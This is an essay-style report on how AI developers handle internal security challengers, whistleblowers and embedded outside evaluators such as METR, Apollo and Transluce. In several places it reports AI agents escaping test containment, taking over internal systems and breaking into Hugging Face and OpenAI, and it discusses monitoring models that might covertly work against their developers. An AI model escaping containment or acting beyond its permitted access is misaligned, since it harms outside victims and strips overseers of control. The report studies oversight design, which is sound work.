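On November 2 OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral, the company that had broken into Anthropic's business systems, would test OpenAI's defences with its own models. OpenAI gave no starting date. It also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for critical bug reports. Pogorelec (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that the top reward had risen to $172,000 with bonuses. It had already been $100,000, so the fourfold rise must apply to more ordinary critical findings.

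Larger rewards do not ensure that anyone reads reports promptly, though they may attract more researchers. In September Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations to an attacker who already had access to the user's device. He says the report sat in the bounty system until he wrote to friends at OpenAI and to its security chief, Dane Stuckey. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

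### What moved the company

The order of events rules out some explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect.

| Change in 2026 | What had already happened | What came too late to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Artifactory, July 5–6 | Staff warnings; the agents' takeover of Artifactory | The break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Engineers moved to security, August | All of the above, plus the break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI | The main public government pressure; Cathedral's announcement |
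| Pause in training, September 20 | All of the above, plus more unauthorized internet access | The October dismissals; the California subpoena |
| Cathedral sprint and larger bounties, November 2 | All of the above, plus government investigations and Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic | Publication of the Reuters story on November 3 |

Employees had been giving warnings for almost four years before the August reassignment, so warnings alone were evidently not enough to cause it. They may still have contributed, because engineers who had complained for years about access to the code probably knew where to start, and their earlier reports may have supplied part of the backlog.

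The July incident is a more likely trigger. If the reassignment had been equally likely in any of the 48 months between the launch of ChatGPT and November 2026, the chance of it falling in the month after the incident would be about 2%. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because AI agents were becoming better at attacks during 2026 and the company had growing reasons to act anyway.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* and the action plan in OpenAI's technical report both tie the stricter requirements to the incident. But OpenAI's description of the sprint gives a different reason, that new models let it examine its systems more deeply, and doesn't mention staff warnings. Both reasons can be true, though a company has an obvious interest in presenting repairs as improvements it had the foresight to make.

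OpenAI learned of Hacktron's break-in on July 25, four days after announcing the Hugging Face incident, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Hacktron's demonstration led to a repair the same day, but the company-wide effort could have followed from either event or both. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, first complained that the researchers had gone to such lengths to expose the weakness, but he later apologized.

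Public pressure from the government mostly came later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management had to take responsibility for its agents' break-ins. California's attorney general sent the company an investigative subpoena around the end of that month, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. These actions can't explain what OpenAI did in August, although officials may have spoken to the company privately before then. The public pressure could have influenced the November announcement.

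Press coverage could also have prompted the new sprint. Reuters published its story the day after OpenAI announced the sprint, but reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so OpenAI may have known the story was coming.

The Hugging Face incident also shifted more of the loss from a model's escape onto OpenAI. Much of the damage from an escape during a test would otherwise fall on outsiders, while OpenAI would bear the losses from any delay to its releases. Once the escape was public, the company had to answer to the victims, reporters and regulators. Responders had seen most of the technical danger in June but had not stopped the test, which suggests that publicity and a real victim mattered more than further proof of the danger.

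Staff could sometimes change OpenAI's decisions even when no incident had occurred. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who helped push the company towards supporting state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticized. These researchers are scarce and could easily find other jobs, which gives leaders a reason to listen, as Hirschman argued. Cancelling a donation also costs a company much less than delaying a new model.

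One case suggests that a warning could also stop an expensive release. On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then, it had already paused training after another containment failure. Warnings may therefore have more effect after an incident, when managers find them easier to believe and ignoring them is harder to defend. This evidence comes from one company in one unusual year, and it probably leaves out warnings that led to unpublicized repairs.

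### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. On October 9 it called this a "breach of trust" and said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

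The researchers had posted an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers the day before. They denied mishandling sensitive information. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for the investigation. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

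Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Chan's report gives no comparable explanation for Wang's dismissal.

OpenAI has not published the information at issue, and its October statements did not name the organization that received it. Nolan writes that, according to Bloomberg, at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A diagram of how internal systems connect could help METR understand how the agents escaped, but it could also help an attacker plan a break-in. Nobody outside the dispute can judge how dangerous the material was to share without knowing how detailed it was.

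The dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both, OpenAI objected to employees sharing material with outsiders, and the employees said that they had removed sensitive details and that OpenAI was really objecting to their concerns about safety or security. The disputes may be similar because OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics, or because people who worry about safety are more likely to consult outsiders and so break those rules.

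It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar technical details for a commercial purpose, such as getting help from a supplier. Its explanation for the October dismissals would look weaker if it only warned those employees, and the researchers' claim of punishment would be harder to sustain if it dismissed them too. Neither side has offered such cases.

All three disclosed information rather than demonstrating a weakness, and the dispute is over whether they had permission to disclose it. Their case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an employee who broke into one of its systems to show that it was insecure. It may be better evidence of whether employees will give warnings in future. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had left former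 colleagues "afraid to speak".

That fear is plausible, since Morrison and Milliken argued that employees draw such lessons even when they are wrong about why a colleague lost a job. But the evidence for it comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. A survey of current staff, or a count of internal reports before and after October, would be better evidence.

### Why the law may not protect the researchers

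Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. That may be true in the everyday sense of the word, but legal protection depends on what an employee reports and to whom.

California law generally forbids a company to fire an employee for sending the state attorney general, or a manager with the authority to investigate, a document that she reasonably believes shows the company breaking a safety law. That protection does not normally apply if she sends the document to a private research group or a newspaper. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, which studies AI law, drew this distinction in comments that Nolan quotes. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside AI safety organization, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had treated the researchers fairly.

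California's newer rules for AI whistleblowers also focus on reports to public authorities and within the company. Congress has mostly protected private-sector employees through separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Baig used against Meta, mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, and OpenAI had not yet gone public when it dismissed the researchers. Even a report to the right recipient may not be protected, because a poorly secured test environment can be dangerous without breaking any law.

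Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private groups. There is a good argument for that view, since a company cannot control how an outside group stores its secrets, and an employee may misjudge which details would help an attacker. The counterargument is that an employee who follows the law exactly could end up reporting a technical problem to a government office where nobody can assess it, while a specialist group such as METR has people who can.

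Korbak's case is less clear than an ordinary leak because OpenAI had chosen METR and made him its contact. He had permission to talk to METR, and the disagreement is about how far that permission went. A penetration tester would normally have rules of engagement to settle that. OpenAI has not publicly said which limit Korbak crossed, or whether anyone had explained it to him beforehand.

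## How AI developers could give internal challengers a standing role

Clearer written rules might have prevented the dispute over how much Korbak could tell METR. An internal challenger, whose job is to look for failures in their own organization and report them, needs such rules before starting. They also need somebody who has to act on what they find. Seven design choices could help:

| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
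|---|---|---|---|
| Written permission and limits, before the test | Nobody can distinguish a test from a break-in | Standard practice; clear trouble in cases without it | Testers miss whatever lies outside the limits |
| Reporting line above the unit being tested | The unit's manager buries a bad result | Case histories from NASA and airport security | Senior people's time |
| Named owner and deadline for each finding | Findings get lost | Government audits; company records showing a correlation | Pressure to make quick, narrow fixes |
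| Independent retest | Repairs that do not work | Strong evidence of the problem: 26.5% of retested fixes failed at AppSec Labs | About five hours per retest |
| Search for the same flaw elsewhere | Narrow fixes | The same weaknesses recur in audits | Hard to predict; may exceed the first repair |
| Safe harbour for staff who test in good faith | Silence, or secret tests | Weak and indirect | Harder to discipline someone careless |
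| Right to go to the board, a regulator or the public | Leaders ignore a finding | A few cases, some of which ended badly for the employee | Secrets may get out |

Most of this evidence comes from organizations that lacked a feature and then failed. They usually had other problems too, so it is hard to tell how much the missing feature would have helped. The case for each choice therefore rests mainly on how directly it deals with a known cause of failure.

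### Why permission has to come first

On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网.

Suppose an employee hid a recorder in a room to prove that a spy could. Until they reported it, they would be behaving just as a spy would. Explaining afterwards would not help much, because a spy could give the same explanation. If the head of security had signed and dated a page beforehand naming the room, the device and the day, investigators could check the story in minutes.

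The page should also state which systems the challenger may test, which data they must not open or copy, when to stop, and whom to call. It should name the people who may receive the results, since OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information.

Limits on what challengers may test make the tests less realistic, because attackers ignore those limits. A challenger who thinks the rules exclude an important system should be able to ask in writing to test it and get a written answer. A refusal may be reasonable, but the written record lets the board see who refused and why.

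### Getting a finding repaired

If challengers report to the manager of the system they are testing, they depend on her to pass on bad news about her own work. Their findings need to go to someone above her, and at an AI developer even a senior executive may not be high enough. At OpenAI, executives reportedly put release dates ahead of employees' complaints about monitoring. A board committee has less to lose from a delay, although its members still want the company to succeed.

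Each finding also needs one owner with the authority and budget to fix it. Pentagon auditors found that weaknesses often stayed open because no such person knew about them. It is harder to tell whether deadlines help, because the companies that meet them in penetration-test records may simply be better run. A deadline is most likely to help if missing it automatically sends the finding to the next level of management, so that no junior employee has to complain about a senior one.

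Retesting takes comparatively little time. At five hours each, retests of 40 findings a year would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. The tester should come from outside the unit that made the repair and also look for the same flaw elsewhere.

Safe harbour for staff needs to protect them from losing their jobs as well as from lawsuits. A company could promise not to dismiss, demote or sue employees who stay within the written limits, stop when they reach sensitive data, keep no copies and report within a day. There is little evidence that this would bring in more reports, since Edmondson's work on psychological safety in teams did not cover employees who test other people's systems.

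The last choice matters when everyone inside has heard the finding and nobody acts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees part of this right. Large AI developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. The statute covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably excludes a payments engineer who notices an open repository.

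Going public carries the greatest risk because describing an unfixed weakness also helps attackers. A company could let challengers publish a general account after the board has had a fixed time to respond, but withhold technical details until the weakness is fixed. Managers would then know that they couldn't keep a finding secret by ignoring it.

### An open repository, from discovery to retest

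Suppose Maya, an engineer at an AI developer, is helping her colleague Tom with the code for a payment page. She notices that his screen shows folders from a restricted repository that holds plans for an unreleased model. Tom worked on that model last year and no longer needs access.

The company's rules let any employee confirm an access problem if the account's owner is present. Maya may look at the list of folders, but she may not open a file, copy anything or use Tom's password. Tom reloads the page, they see that the folders still appear, and they stop. If Maya had opened three files to see how serious the problem was, the company would have had to find out what she had read and whether she had kept any of it. Schwartz similarly made his position worse when he went back for better figures.

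Maya reports the problem that afternoon to the company's challenge team, which is separate from the unit that runs the repository. The team confirms the problem and assigns it to Lena, who manages access to the repository. Lena has one day to close Tom's access and 30 days to deal with the cause.

She removes Tom's access within the hour, which is a narrow fix. She then checks the records to see whether anyone has used old access to read the plans, and finds nothing unusual. If someone had, the finding would have become an incident and gone to investigators.

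Next she looks for the cause. The company adds people to a project's access group when they join and relies on their managers to remove them when they leave. The group has 400 accounts, and the project's managers can justify only 260. Lena removes the other 140. She also gets the company to change the system so that access to any repository ends when a person changes teams, unless a manager renews it. The drawback is that some people will lose access they still need and will have to wait for a manager to renew it.

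On day 30, a tester from outside Lena's unit tries Tom's account again, with his agreement. The tester then checks people who have changed teams since the repair, because their accounts show whether the new system works or whether Lena only cleared the backlog.

The tester also checks a random sample of the company's other repositories. If one in 20 of them still had the problem, a sample of 20 would miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

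Suppose the tester finds that the change never reached an older group of repositories. The finding stays open, and because the deadline has passed, it goes to the board's safety committee. Maya also gets a message explaining what has and has not changed. Without it, she might assume that nobody had read her report and keep quiet about the next problem.

### Anthropic's internal team and the METR staff

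Anthropic has employed internal challengers since at least January 2024, when Evan Hubinger announced its Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team's job is to attack the company's methods for making models behave as intended and its tests of whether they do. In October 2025, Anthropic published the team's review of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Such a team can see more than most outsiders, but Anthropic pays its members and decides what they may publish.

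METR, an outside organization, has read some of Anthropic's internal criticism. Its reviews from early 2026 drew on, among other evidence, a draft of an internal review, five passages missing from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. A company will find it harder to quietly drop an internal objection once someone outside has read it.

METR's access grew that autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They are embedded assessors, members of an outside evaluation body who work inside a company. Anthropic compares them to resident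 examiners in banks.

Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides which information falls into them. Narrow categories do little to protect a report if the company can interpret them broadly.

The first big report from this period shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR started work on August 12 and spent eleven weeks on it, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees and conducting some fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These redaction terms were broader than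 those announced in October, perhaps because the work had started earlier.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers about the redactions. That is much better than silence because readers know how much they rely on METR's judgement, though they still cannot check most of it.

Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible for a report about how quickly Anthropic improves its models. By contrast, METR found no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from those it noted, in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. How much a developer redacts may therefore depend as much on the report's subject as on the rules.

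Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, so they need to see each other's evidence and argue about it. Retesting Tom's account gives a clear result, but an assessor judging a model's intentions may make mistakes that only another expert would notice.

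According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Embedded assessors can therefore demonstrate weaknesses from the inside, with permission and without depending on the company for a job.

### OpenAI's assessors and automatic tests

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes something narrower. Four organizations will each study part of the company's safety work:

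- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception.
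- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can ask them to remove non-public information, and they cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may tell the public what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

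The terms also let Transluce take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep an embarrassing result from it. However, Transluce's published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to fix what Transluce finds. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors do give the company time to fix findings before publication. The delay protects users during a repair, but without a fixed end date it could also protect a company that is slow to start one.

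*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, which applies to employees' warnings. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against rumours and mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

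Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and argued that employees can help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

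The arrangement led to a dispute within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a team of six that would spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access the company had intended to give. He also said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during talks, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

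OpenAI had publicly promised access to "selected" models and training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), but "selected" could mean any number. Written limits prevent disputes only if they specify details such as which models, how many checkpoints and which records. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the narrower access could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Still, Apollo had kept the right to explain its limits publicly. Without that right, outsiders might have learned of the problem only from a thin final report.

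OpenAI has also changed its internal checks. In September it began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. It now writes safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. Challengers can test the specific claims in a safety case, such as a claim that a monitor would notice a certain kind of misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around such claims, but warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

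OpenAI also uses its strongest models to test its containment continually. A model can repeat such tests far more often than a human team and does not report to a manager who might take offence. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone still has to give the order, and in June 2026 OpenAI's responders let the test run.

### The White House accord and state laws

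Companies can withdraw most of these arrangements, but governments have begun to expect some of them. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

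Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies should have formed their teams. A company could meet the earlier deadline by renaming an existing team. The standards will matter more if they specify whom the team reports to, who must reply to it, and whether it can publish anything.

Three states have passed laws that bind large AI developers. California requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and it will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger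 incentive than the fine.

A published framework can help an internal challenger such as Maya. Without one, she can show only that too many people have access to a repository. If the company has publicly said that it restricts this access, she can also show that it is not doing what it said, which gives lawyers and directors a reason to care.

Illinois goes furthest on outside checks. Its law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor that the law requires is harder to dismiss than one the company invites. But an annual audit can miss a problem that appears and disappears between audits, and employees would still need the company's permission to test a system.

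### Captured challengers

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

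There are some safeguards against this. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, and METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR has also publicly contradicted the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured assessor would probably have left that out. Findings that threatened an expensive release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

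Gyges is right about revocable authority. A bank examiner has legal authority from the state, while METR works by invitation, which can be withdrawn. Anthropic planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support might narrow this difference.

An assessor that might one day sell itself to a developer has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is reassuring.

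An internal team's challenges can also become a ritual in which everyone expects the challenger to object and nobody listens. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that a person assigned to disagree stimulates less original thinking than someone who really disagrees. Security challengers have an advantage here, because opening a door that should be locked is evidence of a weakness whether or not the challenger is sincere.

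A company can check whether its challengers still find flaws by planting some harmless ones. Suppose it plants ten, and the team finds six of them along with 30 real ones. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, the team is finding about 60% of flaws, so there are probably about 50 real ones, 20 of them undiscovered. The estimate is rough, but a team that finds none of the planted flaws is clearly not making a real effort.

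### Delays, leaks and spies

Tests slow down work, and AI developers believe that even short delays can lose them their lead. But containment failures also cause delays. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one in September 2026. A monthly test that delayed training by half a day would take 22 months to add up to the same delay. Testing saves time overall only if it prevents some of these failures. Companies can also limit the delay by using the power to stop a run only for serious findings and letting minor ones wait.

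Outside challengers give attackers another place to look for secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its public systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Assessors can reduce the risk by working in the developer's building and on the developer's devices, as Transluce's staff will.

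Too much secrecy leaves flaws unrepaired because the people who could fix them don't know about them. A challenge team could tell every department that old project groups may still have access to restricted code, without listing which repositories are still open.

A spy might also use safe harbour as a cover story. It should therefore protect only people who follow the written rules, and the company should keep its ordinary monitoring on during tests. If security staff catch someone copying files, they can check whether the person had permission. An employee with permission to view a list of folders is not protected if they copy the contents, so a spy gains little from the rules beyond what an ordinary staff account already provides.

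A spy on the challenge team itself would be much more dangerous, because the team keeps a list of unrepaired weaknesses. The company can require two people for each sensitive test, have a separate department keep the records, and let each challenger see only the findings they are working on. These precautions will slow the team down. The surest protection is to keep the list short, which requires owners to make repairs on time.
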